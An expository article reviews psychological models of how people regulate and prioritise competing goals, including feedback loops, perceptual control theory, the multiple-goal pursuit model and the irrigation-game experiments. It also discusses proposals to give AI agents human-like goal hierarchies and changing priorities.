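# Human goal regulation as a model for AI agents with changing priorities

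## Feedback loops, competing goals and why AI researchers look at them

Self-regulation is how people set, pursue and revise goals as their own state and their surroundings change. Hofmann and Inzlicht (2026) use the term in this broad sense in *Self-Regulation* and reserve "self-control" for advancing one motive over another when the two conflict. Psychologists have studied self-regulation since the mid-twentieth century, largely with ideas borrowed from engineering. The central idea is the feedback loop, in which a person compares how things are with how they should be and acts on the difference. More recently, some researchers have asked whether artificial agents, meaning programs that choose their own actions over many steps, should manage their goals in a similar way.

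At seven in the evening, a student has an essay due at noon the next day, has promised to phone her brother, and has not eaten since breakfast. *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization?* points out that goals like these often draw on the same time, energy or money, and hers all need the same few hours. She has to decide which goal to spend the next half hour on, how hard to work at it and when to stop. She may also revise a goal, for example by shortening the essay or postponing the call until Sunday. An hour later, her priorities have changed because she has eaten, the essay is a page longer, and her brother has texted that he goes to bed at ten.

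### The parts of the loop

Carver and Scheier (1998), in *Principles of Feedback Control*, give the negative feedback loop four elements: an input function, a reference value, a comparator and an output function. In a heating system with a thermostat, the input function is the sensor, which supplies the present temperature as the system perceives it, accurately or not. The reference value is the temperature set on the dial; in a person, it is the goal. The comparator finds the difference between the two, which psychologists call the discrepancy, and the output function turns the discrepancy into action, here by running the boiler. As the room warms, the sensor registers the change and the discrepancy shrinks. The loop is called negative because the action works against the discrepancy.

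Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, put the loop into four equations, one for each step on the way round:

- p = Ki·Qi (the perception p depends on some quantity Qi in the world)
- e = r − p (the error e is the reference value r minus the perception)
- Qo = Ko·e (the action Qo grows with the error)
- Qi = Kf·Qo + Kd·D (the quantity in the world depends on the action and on a disturbance D)

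Each K is a constant that converts one amount into another. Substituting the equations into one another and solving for p gives

p = [G / (1 + G)]·r + [Ki·Kd / (1 + G)]·D

where G = Ki·Ko·Kf is the loop gain, the strength with which a signal affects itself after one trip round the loop. As G grows, the first fraction approaches 1 and the second approaches 0, so the perception settles near the reference value whatever the disturbance does.

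Some invented numbers make this concrete. Set the dial at 20 degrees, let the room settle at 5 without heating, and take a gain of 99 with Ki and Kd both equal to 1. The heated room settles at 19.85 degrees. If the weather turns and the unheated room would now settle at −5, the heated one settles at 19.75: ten degrees of cold have cost a tenth of a degree. With a gain of 9 they would cost a whole degree. (The equations fit a heater whose output rises with the error; most household boilers simply switch on and off.)

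An onlooker who did not know about the dial would see a boiler responding to the weather. Powers and colleagues call this the behavioural illusion, and think it long misled psychologists into treating people and animals as devices that turn a stimulus into a response. One of their demonstrations shows how far an action can differ from its purpose. Participants use a mouse to move a white dot around the four sides of a red rectangle, while the software transforms the mouse's position so that the hand has to move in an almost perfect circle. Participants believe their hand is tracing a rectangle, even after they learn the truth. Their goal concerns what they see, so they move their hand in whatever way keeps the dot on the rectangle.

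In another demonstration, a person spent one minute trying to keep a cursor on a moving target and missed by an average of 10% of the target's range. A feedback model with suitable settings reproduced the person's movements to within 3.6%, and the match was best with a delay of about 133 milliseconds between perception and action. Feedback was therefore fast enough to guide behaviour in this task, contrary to an old objection. But steering a cursor is very different from writing an essay, and the model's settings were fitted to the same run it was tested on.

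Powers and colleagues also cite experiments on rats that got all their food by pressing a lever. The number of presses required per gram varied from 20 to 1,000, yet the rats kept eating 20 to 25 grams a day, so their pressing rose from a few hundred presses a day to 20,000 or more. Powers and colleagues argue that a theory in which rewards strengthen behaviour cannot explain this, since less food per press ought to mean less pressing. But a reward theory predicts much the same result if food is worth more to a hungrier animal. The experiment does illustrate what a reference value adds, which is an amount that counts as enough.

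### How the idea reached psychology

Engineers had the feedback loop before psychologists did. Powers and colleagues trace it to H. S. Black of Bell Labs, who worked out in August 1927 how negative feedback could steady a telephone amplifier. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the general science of communication and control "cybernetics". Psychologists at that time relied heavily on the reflex arc, in which a stimulus produces a response.

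Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, proposed a loop in place of the reflex arc. Their opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, uses an everyday example: while brushing your teeth, you decide to answer a neglected pile of letters after lunch, and you leave the envelopes and stamps to be dealt with as they come up. They take seriously the complaint that earlier cognitive theories explained what a rat knows about a maze but not how that knowledge produces movement, leaving the animal "buried in thought". Their unit of behaviour, Test-Operate-Test-Exit, fills this gap. With the letters, you test whether any remain unanswered, answer one if so, test again, and stop when the pile has gone. Answering one letter contains smaller cycles of the same kind.

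In the same year, William Powers and two colleagues published a theory in which loops control other loops. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, reprints its summary, which lists six proposed levels, from spinal reflexes up to "system concepts" such as a person's idea of society. In 1973 he presented the argument to a wider audience in the journal *Science* and in a book. The *Science* article discusses in detail a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on. The rat moves right if it is standing to the left of the lever, and left if it is standing to the right. The same stimulus is followed by opposite movements but a constant result, which makes sense if the animal controls the result. Powers added that a good control system, seen on a suitable time scale, mostly maintains a goal state it has already reached. An apparently long effort to reach a goal may come from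 a slow loop, or from a higher loop that keeps changing the reference values of the loops below it.

The personality and social psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier applied the feedback loop to everyday human goals in books published in 1981 and 1998. Hofmann and Inzlicht single out their version as the most notable descendant of cybernetics in the field. Mary Powers (1994) complained that Carver, Scheier and the psychologists who followed them had distorted key concepts of William Powers's theory and added elements that did not fit it. Even so, most research on how people manage several goals at once has grown from Carver and Scheier's looser version.

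### Higher goals and lower goals

The model of a single loop does not specify where the loop's reference value comes from. Powers found an answer by considering how the brain can move a leg when spinal reflexes resist any change in the muscles they control. Switching the reflexes off and on again would need elaborate extra machinery. It is simpler for a higher centre to change the reflex's reference value, and the reflex then brings the limb to the new position. Powers applied the same principle at every higher level. The output of a higher loop is the reference value of the loop below it, and only the lowest loops produce muscular force.

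In *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, Watkins (2011) gives the example of the goal of being an honest person, which sets the standard of telling a particular friend the truth. Asking why someone does something identifies a higher goal in the hierarchy, and asking how identifies a lower one. Lower reference values also change faster. Driving to a friend's house takes many turns of the wheel, and each turn takes many changes in muscle tension, while the wish to be a good friend may stay the same for decades.

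Researchers haven't settled how many levels of goals there are. Powers and colleagues list eleven, which they still call tentative after fifty years of work. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* attributes nine to Carver and Scheier but uses only three: improving one's health, walking 10,000 steps a day and taking a particular walk. In *Multiple goals*, Unsworth, Yeo and Beck (2014) reviewed research from several branches of psychology and management and sorted goals into values, identities, long-term projects and tasks, but warned that the categories overlap.

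The structure is also more complicated than a tree. One goal can have several means, which psychologists call equifinality. The student, for example, can finish her essay tonight, get up at six, or ask for an extension. A single means can also serve several goals (multifinality). Supper with a classmate who is writing on the same topic would feed her, give her company and perhaps help with the essay. According to Unsworth and colleagues, people tend to choose tasks that serve several goals, and they commit more strongly to a goal that has many means, though this second effect may hold only early on.

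Goals can also hinder one another. In an example from Watkins, "always tell the truth" and "don't upset other people" may both serve the higher goal of being considerate, but they conflict when a friend has a bad haircut. Thinking about the higher goal can help a person see other ways to be considerate or decide which rule matters more in that situation. The links between goals were least tested at the top of the hierarchy, which would matter most to anyone copying it into a machine. Unsworth and colleagues found that researchers had demonstrated links between tasks and projects, but had mostly inferred those at the level of identities and values from correlations or theory. They found no research on how people manage several values at once.

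The psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke doubted that closing gaps could drive the whole process of goal regulation. They argued that a person can close any gap by abandoning the goal, and that successful people often open new gaps by setting themselves harder goals. Unsworth and colleagues reply that goals form a hierarchy, so dropping a project opens a gap in the identity or value it served, and a harder goal at one level can be the means of closing a gap at the level above. They cite computer models and field data in support. This reply works well for goals that have a level above them, but the top level needs a further explanation. In Powers's theory, inherited reference values for vital quantities such as body temperature provide part of that explanation. When one of them goes unmet for long, the control systems start to reorganise at random and continue until the gap closes.

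### Choosing between loops

None of this settles what the student does at seven o'clock. She has a discrepancy on each of her three goals and only one pair of hands. Expectancy-value theory, which has its roots in the economic idea of utility, deals with the choice itself. People weigh how much an outcome is worth to them and how likely they are to attain it; *Aiming at a Moving Target* places this weighing at the moment when a person decides which of several possible goals to pursue. In its simplest form the theory multiplies the two:

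priority of a goal = expectancy × value

Expectancy runs from 0, no chance of success, to 1, certainty. Because it is multiplied by value, a goal with an expectancy of 0 scores 0 no matter how much it is worth. Suppose a good essay is worth 10 to the student and she gives herself a 0.4 chance of writing one by noon, while the phone call is worth 5 and has a 0.9 chance of going well. The essay scores 4 and the call 4.5, so she picks up the phone, although the essay matters twice as much to her.

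The product of value and expectancy ranks a person's goals at one instant, but it doesn't specify how either will change once she has acted. The feedback loop accounts for change over time, because every action alters the discrepancy between a goal and the current state. Later models combine the two by making the value of working on a goal depend on the gap that remains. People also stay preoccupied with one goal when it is time to pursue another. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* describes a teenager who remembers, just before a basketball final, that she has missed an exam, and who keeps worrying about expulsion when she needs to focus fully on the game.

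### Reward, policy and weights

Engineers who build artificial agents face the same choice but describe it in different terms. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that the designers have attached to the outcome. The agent's policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

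Unlike a reference value, a reward doesn't necessarily set a point at which an agent is finished. A thermostat set to 20 degrees stops heating when the room reaches that temperature, but an agent that earns a point for every parcel it delivers can always earn more by delivering another, unless its designers set a limit. The two ideas can be combined. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change* treats a reduction in the discrepancy from the reference value as a reinforcer of the behaviour that produced it.

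Most useful agents have more than one thing to do. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each objective, and the most common way to combine them is a weighted sum. For a warehouse robot that should deliver parcels and keep its distance from people, it might be

total reward = 0.7 × (parcels delivered) − 0.3 × (times it came too close to someone)

The objective weights, 0.7 and 0.3, set a fixed exchange rate between parcels and close passes. One extra parcel adds 0.7, so it outweighs two close passes, which subtract 0.6, but not three, which subtract 0.9. The rate is the same whether the building is empty or a school class is visiting.

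A robot trained with fixed weights can still adapt its behaviour to its situation. It can learn to recharge when its battery runs low, for example, because a robot with a flat battery delivers nothing. Problems arise when circumstances change how much the outcomes matter, as when the school visits or a manager starts to prefer care to speed. Unless the designers foresaw the change and wrote it into the reward, the robot keeps weighing the outcomes as before. Editing the two weights afterwards is not enough, because training has already fitted the policy to the old ones. The designers must either retrain the robot or have trained a policy from the start that takes the weights as an input. The student, by contrast, changed her priorities between seven and eight o'clock without any retraining.

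### Muraven's proposal

The psychologist Mark Muraven proposed copying the human arrangement directly. In *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), he sketched an agent based on what researchers know about people's goals, and he developed the idea two months later in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017). He starts from the four-part loop but emphasizes the interaction of many conflicting loops, which in his account makes an agent autonomous. His design has four main features.

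The agent's goals form a hierarchy. Designers need to specify only the few permanent goals at the top, because the agent discovers the rest by exploration. For people, Muraven suggests top goals that include competence, social connection and survival. His second paper borrows a taxonomy of human motives in five clusters, which adds morality and personal growth. When a subgoal is blocked, the agent should look for another way to reach the goal above it. For example, someone who wants company and can't reach a friend by phone tries a second friend, and then perhaps posts on Facebook, before giving up for the evening. The agent should be more reluctant to drop goals that are higher in the hierarchy.

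In Muraven's account, the top goals are independent, all active, and meant to conflict. To choose among them, he turns to temporal motivation theory, which extends expectancy-value theory by adding the time until an outcome and the greater weight people give to losses. He finds the theory too static and gives the example of a person building a shed who runs out of nails. Buying nails becomes a higher priority, but if the shop has closed, painting the trim or answering e-mail takes its place. He also warns that progress on one goal can move the agent further from another, so that it alternates between them, undoing its own work and wasting resources while appearing to keep a balance. He proposes a control process that selects one goal and inhibits the rest, and suggests that engineers model each goal as a separate agent within one decision-making body.

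People feel good when they are progressing toward a goal fast enough and bad when they aren't, and these feelings shift their priorities and effort. Muraven wants an artificial counterpart that an AI agent cannot easily ignore, alter or satisfy by other means, as people sometimes do with drugs. Because results can lag far behind effort, the agent should also be able to reward itself for small steps.

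With goal fatigue, the longer an agent suppresses its other goals, the weaker the suppression should become, until the agent switches even from a task that is going well.

Muraven expects such an agent to be safer than one with a single goal, but acknowledges that it would also be easily distracted, prone to giving up and perhaps less efficient. Even multifinality has a drawback, since studying in a group may serve both friendship and grades but teach less than studying alone.

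Neither paper contains an implementation, an experiment or equations. Muraven says he left equations out of the first paper for simplicity. Without them, the papers give no rule for how strongly the emotional signal should move priorities or how fast fatigue should build. It is also unclear how a program would measure its progress towards something like competence. Muraven says the top goals still need to be formally specified and goal switching needs better models. He also warns that engineers might have to verify every trained system separately, because each would acquire its goals through its own training history.

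## How distance from a goal and the chance of reaching it set its priority

People who divide their time between two goals tend to work on the one that is further behind, but as the deadline approaches, they tend to switch to the one nearer completion. *What to Do?* (Schmidt and DeShon, 2007) found this pattern in people making class schedules for two fictitious colleges. In 2010, Schmidt and two other psychologists published a model that explains the pattern by letting both a goal's value and the person's expectancy of reaching it change as the person works. Researchers have since extended the model several times.

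### The scheduling experiment

Schmidt (2003), in *Self-Regulation in Concurrent Multiple-Goal Contexts*, describes in full an experiment with the same task and the same kinds of incentives. He analysed the choices of 248 people, who each spent 30 minutes making schedules for students at ABC College and XYZ College. Each college's line started with five students, and 19 more joined it at irregular intervals. The goal for each college was to have nobody waiting at the end.

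Participants could open only one college's scheduling screen at a time, so the computer could record, second by second, which goal they were working on. They could always see the length of both lines and the time left. Every six minutes the program paused, and participants reported how far they felt they were from each goal and how many students they expected to have left at the end. Schmidt made the workload heavy on purpose, and only 14% of participants emptied both lines.

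Participants spent more of the next six minutes on a college the further they thought it had fallen behind the other. Each extra point of difference on Schmidt's seven-point scale shifted about 6% of that time, or some 22 seconds, to the college that was behind. Schmidt compared each participant's choices at different moments, so the result doesn't merely reflect a habit of neglecting one college.

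However, participants' own earlier choices had partly created these gaps, which makes cause hard to separate from effect. In *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, Ballard, Vancouver and Neal later set the starting gaps themselves, using a computer game about irrigating two crops. In one experiment they kept time pressure (the time a goal still requires divided by the time available) constant. Participants still favoured a crop more when it had further to grow, but the effect was weak.

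In the last six minutes of Schmidt's task, participants' preference reversed, and they gave somewhat more time to the college with the shorter line. Schmidt had not predicted this reversal, which he found in an exploratory analysis and described as modest but statistically significant. It appeared only when he measured the gap by the number of students actually waiting. When he used participants' own estimates of how far behind they were, the preference for the worse-off college weakened over time but did not reverse. This fits poorly with a theory in which the perceived gap drives behaviour, although the seven-point scale for those estimates may be too coarse to detect a small effect.

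The participants' forecasts suggest why the preference changed. Early in the session they gave more time to the college they were less confident about, but later they gave more to the one they were more confident about, perhaps because they no longer believed they could finish both.

Schmidt also varied the incentives. Some participants could earn a $10 voucher by reaching a goal, while others received the voucher at the start and would lose it if they failed. When only one college had a voucher attached, participants spent about 70% of their time on it, whether they could gain or lose the voucher. When both colleges had the same kind of voucher, participants divided their time about equally on average and responded most strongly to differences in progress.

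Avoiding a loss took priority over making a gain. Participants who could gain a voucher at one college and lose one at the other spent 59% of their time on the college where they could lose. Their progress at that college, but not at the other, predicted how they divided the next six minutes. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports a related asymmetry in which people avoid punishment less flexibly than they pursue reward.

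Schmidt and Dolis (2009), in *Something's Got to Give*, found that how people divided their effort between two goals depended on dual-goal expectancy, the perceived chance of reaching both. People who thought they could reach both often worked on the one further behind, while people who thought at least one was out of reach shifted to the nearer one. Goal difficulty affected how people divided their effort, but not how much they got done in total. Schmidt and Dolis concluded that people may partly or wholly abandon one goal to make sure of the other.

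Ballard and colleagues call expectancy the mediator of the shift, the link through which one thing affects another. Schmidt and Dolis call it a moderator, which determines how a gap in progress affects the division of time. The two descriptions are compatible if people's expectancy falls because time is running out, and this then changes how they respond to the gap.

### The multiple-goal pursuit model

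Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt (2010), in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit*, turned this explanation into a computer model built from comparators like the one in a thermostat. They call the comparators "self-regulatory agents", but each is part of one simulated person, not an AI agent. Ballard and colleagues describe the model's four types of comparator and the changes researchers made to the model up to 2016.

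The *time agent* subtracts the current time from the deadline, which gives the time available.

The *task agent* subtracts present performance from the goal, which gives the distance. In the scheduling task, this is the number of students still waiting. Two further quantities depend on the distance:

- valence = importance × distance
- time required = distance × expected time per unit

Valence is the momentary value of working on the goal. The expected time per unit is how long the person believes it takes to close one unit of distance, such as the minutes needed for one schedule.

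The *expectancy agent* compares the time available with the time required and turns the difference into a chance of success between 0 and 1:

E = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(time available − time required)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and γ (gamma) is the person's time sensitivity. The higher γ is, the more steeply expectancy drops once time falls short.

The *choice agent* compares the expected utilities of the goals, where

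U = V × E

and V is valence. The goal with the higher U gets the next stretch of work. That work shortens one distance, the clock moves on, and the model calculates everything again.

Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt originally calculated expectancy by subtraction and set any negative result to zero. This gave a person with exactly enough time no chance of finishing. In 2016 Ballard and colleagues replaced the subtraction with the S-shaped curve above, which gives that person a chance of 0.5. They also changed the choice agent so that a preference builds up while the person considers what each action might lead to, and the person acts once the preference passes a threshold.

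The 2016 version also covers avoidance goals. Distance has the opposite effect on these goals, so valence falls as the person gets further from the unwanted state.

### A worked example

Suppose a person has two goals with the same deadline, one at distance 8 and the other at distance 4. Both have an importance of 1, each unit of distance takes one unit of time to cover, and γ is 0.5.

| Time left | Distance | Valence | Time to spare | Expectancy | Expected utility |
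|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0.998 | 7.98 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.000 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | −3 | 0.182 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.622 | 2.49 |

With 20 units left, both goals look almost certain, so expectancy hardly matters and the far goal takes priority. With 5 units left, the far goal needs 3 more units than the person has. Its valence is still twice as high, but its expectancy has fallen so much that the near goal takes priority. If the distances stay the same, the two utilities are equal with about 7.4 units left.

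The older subtraction rule also produces a reversal, but an earlier one. With T units of time left, the far goal's utility is 8(T − 8) and the near goal's is 4(T − 4). These are equal when T is 12, which is exactly the time the two goals require together. The simulated person therefore turns to the near goal as soon as there is no longer time for both, much as Schmidt and Dolis's findings would suggest. With these numbers, the S-shaped curve delays the change until there isn't enough time even for the far goal alone.

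The delay can leave the person with neither goal reached. Suppose they start with 10 units of time, always work on the goal with the higher utility, and close one unit of distance per unit of time. Under the subtraction rule, they finish the near goal and give up the far one. Under the S-shaped curve, they work on the far goal until the distances are equal, then alternate between the two and run out of time one unit short of both. If γ is raised to 2, they reach one of the goals, because expectancy then falls fast enough for them to stop alternating.

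Two features of the equations explain the bad result. The model calculates each goal's expectancy as if all the remaining time were available for that goal, so no term represents the chance of reaching both goals. Valence also falls as a goal gets closer, so the last step has the lowest valence, even when that step determines whether the goal is reached.

Similarly, Schmidt's participants without any voucher split their time almost exactly in half, and about 85% of them emptied neither line. More than 60% of those with a voucher for only one college emptied at least one line. The voucher may also have made them work harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing time evenly.

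### Importance and priority

The model distinguishes a goal's importance, which stays constant at least for the length of an experiment, from its priority, which is determined by comparing utilities and can change at every step. In the worked example, the person turns from the far goal to the near one although both remain equally important.

A goal's importance scales how much its distance counts. If the near goal has an importance of 2, its distance of 4 counts as much as a distance of 8 on the other goal. With 20 units left, the utilities are then almost equal, at 8.00 for the near goal and 7.98 for the far one. With 5 units left, the near goal has the higher utility, at 4.98 compared with 1.46.

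The effect of Schmidt's vouchers fits this scheme. A voucher on one college makes that goal more important, so each student waiting there counts for more. To explain the stronger pull of possible losses, Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt proposed that people may see avoiding something as a more important goal than gaining something. Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016), in *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*, point out that this would make people more sensitive to the gap on the avoidance goal, which is what Schmidt found.

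The multiple-goal pursuit model multiplies a goal's importance constant by the remaining distance to the goal, then by the chance of reaching it. The constant resembles an objective weight in multi-objective reinforcement learning, but in the usual weighted sum that weight multiplies only the reward. With the model's formula, a designer could keep the weights fixed and still get an agent whose priorities change with its situation.

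The separation also matters when inferring what a person or a machine values from its behavior. An observer who saw only the last six minutes of Schmidt's experiment might conclude that participants cared less about the college with the longer line, when they may just have thought they could no longer finish it.

### Learning how long a goal takes

The expected time per unit is a belief that can be wrong. A student who thinks a page of her essay takes 20 minutes will plan badly if it takes 40. In the 2010 model, this belief was one of the simulated person's settings. *Change one can believe in* (Vancouver, Weinhardt and Vigo, 2014) added learning, using the same comparator structure as the rest of the model.

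In a learning loop of this kind, the comparator takes the difference between what the person expected and what happened, and the belief shifts to reduce the difference. The simplest rule that does this is

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (observed time per unit − old belief)

If a person expects one unit of time per unit of distance when the true figure is 1.5, a learning rate of 0.2 raises the belief to 1.1 after the first observation, 1.18 after the second and about 1.24 after the third. The belief keeps approaching 1.5 in ever smaller steps. A higher learning rate would get it there sooner but would also make it jump after every unusually fast or slow piece of work.

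A change in this belief can reverse priorities even when the distances, the deadline and the importance of each goal stay the same. In the earlier example, the goals are at distances of 8 and 4, with 10 units of time left. A person who believes that each unit of distance takes 1 unit of time gives the far goal a utility of 5.85 and the near goal 3.81. If the person comes to believe that each unit of distance takes 1.5 units of time, the far goal seems to require 12 units of time, and its utility drops to 2.15. The near goal's utility falls only to 3.52, so the near goal takes priority.

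Participants' rate of progress rose during Schmidt's experiment, even though they had practised beforehand. On average, they made 2.7 more schedules in the last six minutes than in the first six. New students also joined the lines, so a college could fall further behind while participants worked on the other one. Ballard and colleagues note that the learning version covers beliefs about both the rate of progress and uncertainty in the environment.

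People learn how fast they can progress toward a goal mainly by working on it. After a slow start, someone may lower their expectancy of reaching the goal, switch to another and never find out that the work would have sped up. An artificial agent that learned from its own progress in the same way would need some reason to return to neglected goals from time to time and check.

### How well the model holds up

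The 2010 simulations matched Schmidt and DeShon's results, including the reversal. By varying the model's settings, Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt could also account for differences between individuals, such as how early each person changed preference. Valence had more influence early in the simulations and expectancy had more later, as in the worked example.

This shows that a few simple comparisons are enough to produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that people make those comparisons, since the model was designed to explain that very experiment. The reversal also doesn't show which equations are right, because plain subtraction and the S-shaped curve both produce one. The learning version had a somewhat wider test, reproducing results from two experiments that earlier theories of self-regulation could not explain. But one of these was again Schmidt and DeShon's, and both sets of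 results had already been published.

Schmidt, Dolis and Tolli (2009) found in *A Matter of Time* that the effect of relative progress depended jointly on the time left and the volatility of the environment. A reversal like the one in the scheduling task may therefore be weaker or stronger in other kinds of work.

The early experiments on the model also gave both goals the same deadline. When Ballard and colleagues used different deadlines, the 2016 version was the best of four models for only 15 of their 178 participants. In that version, a closer deadline can only lower a goal's priority, by lowering expectancy, but people generally favoured the goal due sooner.

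People may not always do the whole calculation. In *Pursuing Multiple Goals under Time Pressure*, Alister, Ballard and Herbert (2021) gave participants a series of linked choices between goals and limited how long they could think. When thinking time was short, participants tended to rely on a simple rule based on deadlines and made less use of the other information.

*The Development and Validation of a Hierarchical Multiple-Goal Pursuit Model* (2019) raises a similar doubt about whether people simply pick the option with the highest utility at each decision. The doubt comes from comparing people who acted as university advisers with simulations of the model, to which the dissertation adds higher-level goals and a choice of means. People with two tasks preferred a means that advanced both at once, and uncertainty may have strengthened this preference.

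Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, found that people stay with goals they have spent time making progress on, even when switching would be better. The multiple-goal pursuit model only partly explains this persistence. In the model, progress can raise expectancy when time is short, but it also lowers valence by shortening the distance to the goal, and past effort has no value of its own. Aenugu and O'Doherty add a quantity called momentum, which builds up as a person's progress is rewarded and keeps commitment stable when circumstances change. Momentum led to worse results in their experiment, but they show that it can help in more realistic situations.

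Reaching a goal may also be worth something beyond any reward attached to it. *Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement* also reports that people generally divide time and effort according to need, but adds that they may put in more effort for less money. A person who values finishing for its own sake has a reason to complete a nearly finished goal at the point when the model assigns it little valence.

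Together, the experiments provide good evidence that people respond both to how far they are from a goal and to whether they can reach it, but much weaker evidence for any particular equation for combining the two.

### Use in artificial agents

In a narrow sense, the multiple-goal pursuit model is already an artificial agent. In simulations, it chooses a task, the environment changes in response, and it chooses again. But its purpose is to reproduce human choices, including bad ones.

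The practical uses that Ballard and colleagues discuss are only proposals. One is scheduling software that would use the model to spot when people are likely to allocate their time badly and suggest an alternative. Another is to add the model to larger simulations of human performance, which armed forces use to train people, design work roles and decide how many staff they need. The simulated people in these programs tend to behave rigidly, and a model of changing priorities might make them more lifelike. Both proposals would use the model to predict human choices rather than to let an AI agent manage its own goals.

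The model has an explicit rule for when one goal should take priority over another, which Muraven's design for a self-regulating AI agent lacks. The rule requires a distance, a deadline and an estimated rate of progress for each goal. A program can get these for a line of waiting students, but the rule doesn't solve the problem of measuring progress towards Muraven's broad, permanent goals.

An engineer would also have to decide how closely to copy people. In the worked example, using the more realistic expectancy curve led to neither goal being completed, while using the cruder rule it replaced led to one being completed. They could keep the model's structure, in which importance is fixed but distance and chance of success change, and choose the curve with which the agent completes the most goals.

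## How deadlines and risk change priorities

Suppose a person has two six-hour tasks, one due in 10 working hours and the other in 20. Most people would start with the task due sooner, but the multiple-goal pursuit model predicts that they would start with the one due later. Both tasks have a distance of 6, so their valences are equal, and the nearer deadline only lowers expectancy. With γ at 0.5, expectancy is 0.88 for the first task and almost 1 for the second, which makes their expected utilities 5.28 and 5.99.

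Ballard and colleagues point to two older lines of research in which a nearer deadline increases motivation. The first is on time pressure. Bryan and Locke found in 1967 that people who had just enough time for a set of sums worked faster than people who had far too much, and Latham and Locke later found that logging crews worked harder under time pressure. The second is on temporal discounting, the tendency to value an outcome less the longer one has to wait for it. In 1969 Mischel and two colleagues asked children and adults to rate rewards they could have at once, in a day, in a week or in three weeks, and found that rewards were less attractive the longer the delay.

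### Two repairs

Each line of research suggests a change to the model. The first is to calculate valence from time pressure instead of distance:

V = importance × (time required / time available)

The ratio of time needed to time available is 0.6 for the work due in 10 hours and 0.3 for the work due in 20. A ratio of 1 means no time is left to spare. The model also includes expectancy, so a goal under extreme time pressure still loses priority once it looks hopeless.

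The second change leaves valence alone and discounts the expected utility:

U = V × E / (1 + Γ × time available)

Γ (capital gamma) sets how strongly a person discounts distant deadlines. If Γ is 0, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to the original model. The formula comes from temporal motivation theory, which Steel and König published in 2006. Unlike the multiple-goal pursuit model, their theory doesn't describe value and expectancy as changing over time, which fits Muraven's complaint that the theory was too static. Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt included the discounting term in a draft of their 2010 model but removed it because experiments with a shared deadline could not test it.

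With Γ set to 1 per hour, the four possible combinations give these utilities:

| Valence from | Discounting | Work due in 10 hours | Work due in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | No | 5.28 | 5.99 |
| Distance | Yes | 0.480 | 0.285 |
| Time pressure | No | 0.528 | 0.300 |
| Time pressure | Yes | 0.048 | 0.014 |

Only comparisons within a row matter. With either repair alone, the more urgent work comes first, with about 1.7 times the utility of the other work. With both repairs, it has 3.4 times the utility.

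### The farm experiments

Ballard and colleagues used their irrigation game with two crops to find out which version people resemble. Each week a student could water one crop, and each crop had to be 180 cm tall when its growing season ended. In the basic set-up, a watered crop grew 6 cm a week on average and an unwatered one stayed the same on average, with random variation in both. One crop always started at 90 cm with 30 weeks to go, and the experimenters varied the other.

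Whenever one crop's season ended before the other's, a new crop replaced it. Without this replacement, students would have had a sensible reason to water the crop whose season ended first, because they could then have spent all the remaining weeks on the other.

In the first experiment, 48 students made 86,400 decisions. The analysis used the 40,925 made before either crop had reached its target or its deadline. The varied crop had a season of 10 to 50 weeks and between 30 and 150 cm left to grow. Students generally favoured it more when its season was shorter, but when it had 150 cm left to grow, they gave it slightly more water in longer seasons. Ten weeks of constant watering would have added only about 60 cm, so that crop could not reach its target in a short season, and the students seem to have given up on it.

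A shorter season also raises time pressure, so either repair could explain this result. In the second experiment, with 36 students, Ballard and colleagues adjusted the growth rate so that time pressure started at 1. For instance, a crop that had to grow 150 cm in 10 weeks gained 30 cm per watering. They calculated the time required by assuming students watered each crop half the time, so at a pressure of 1 students could still meet both growth targets. Students still favoured the crop with the shorter season, and this effect was much clearer than the weak effect of distance.

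Ballard and colleagues take this as strong evidence for discounting. But they equalized the pressure only at the start of each season, and neglect raises it faster when the season is short. After one week without water, the pressure rises from 1 to 1.11 for a 10-week crop but only to 1.02 for a 50-week crop. Some of the preference for short seasons may therefore have been a response to pressure.

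The third experiment, with 42 students, varied pressure and deadline separately. In short seasons, students gave the crop most priority under moderate pressure, and less when it could wait or was probably beyond saving. In longer seasons, they favoured the crop less overall, and pressure made less difference. The fourth experiment, with 52 students in a laboratory, varied deadline, distance and pressure together. Shorter deadlines again raised priority, and distance again had a weak effect. Pressure had no overall linear effect, which is unsurprising if moderate pressure motivates people most.

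Ballard and colleagues then fitted all four versions of the model to the combined data and scored them with a measure that rewards accurate predictions and penalizes flexibility. The version with both discounting and time pressure was best for 123 of the 178 students (69%). Discounting alone was best for 25 students, 16 of whom came from the second experiment, where the data made it hard to distinguish from the version with both. Time pressure alone was best for 15 students, and the model with neither was best for the other 15.

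This result clearly favors one of the four candidates, though Ballard and colleagues say that a simpler explanation may exist. One possibility is that people are eager to finish things. *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve* attributes choices between sooner and later outcomes to both time discounting and the goal gradient, the growing pull of a goal as it nears completion. A student who waters the crop with the shorter season may likewise want to be done with it. The experiments also don't establish how strong discounting is, because the analysis assumed from the outset that the typical value of Γ was very close to 1, within limits so narrow that the data could barely change the estimate.

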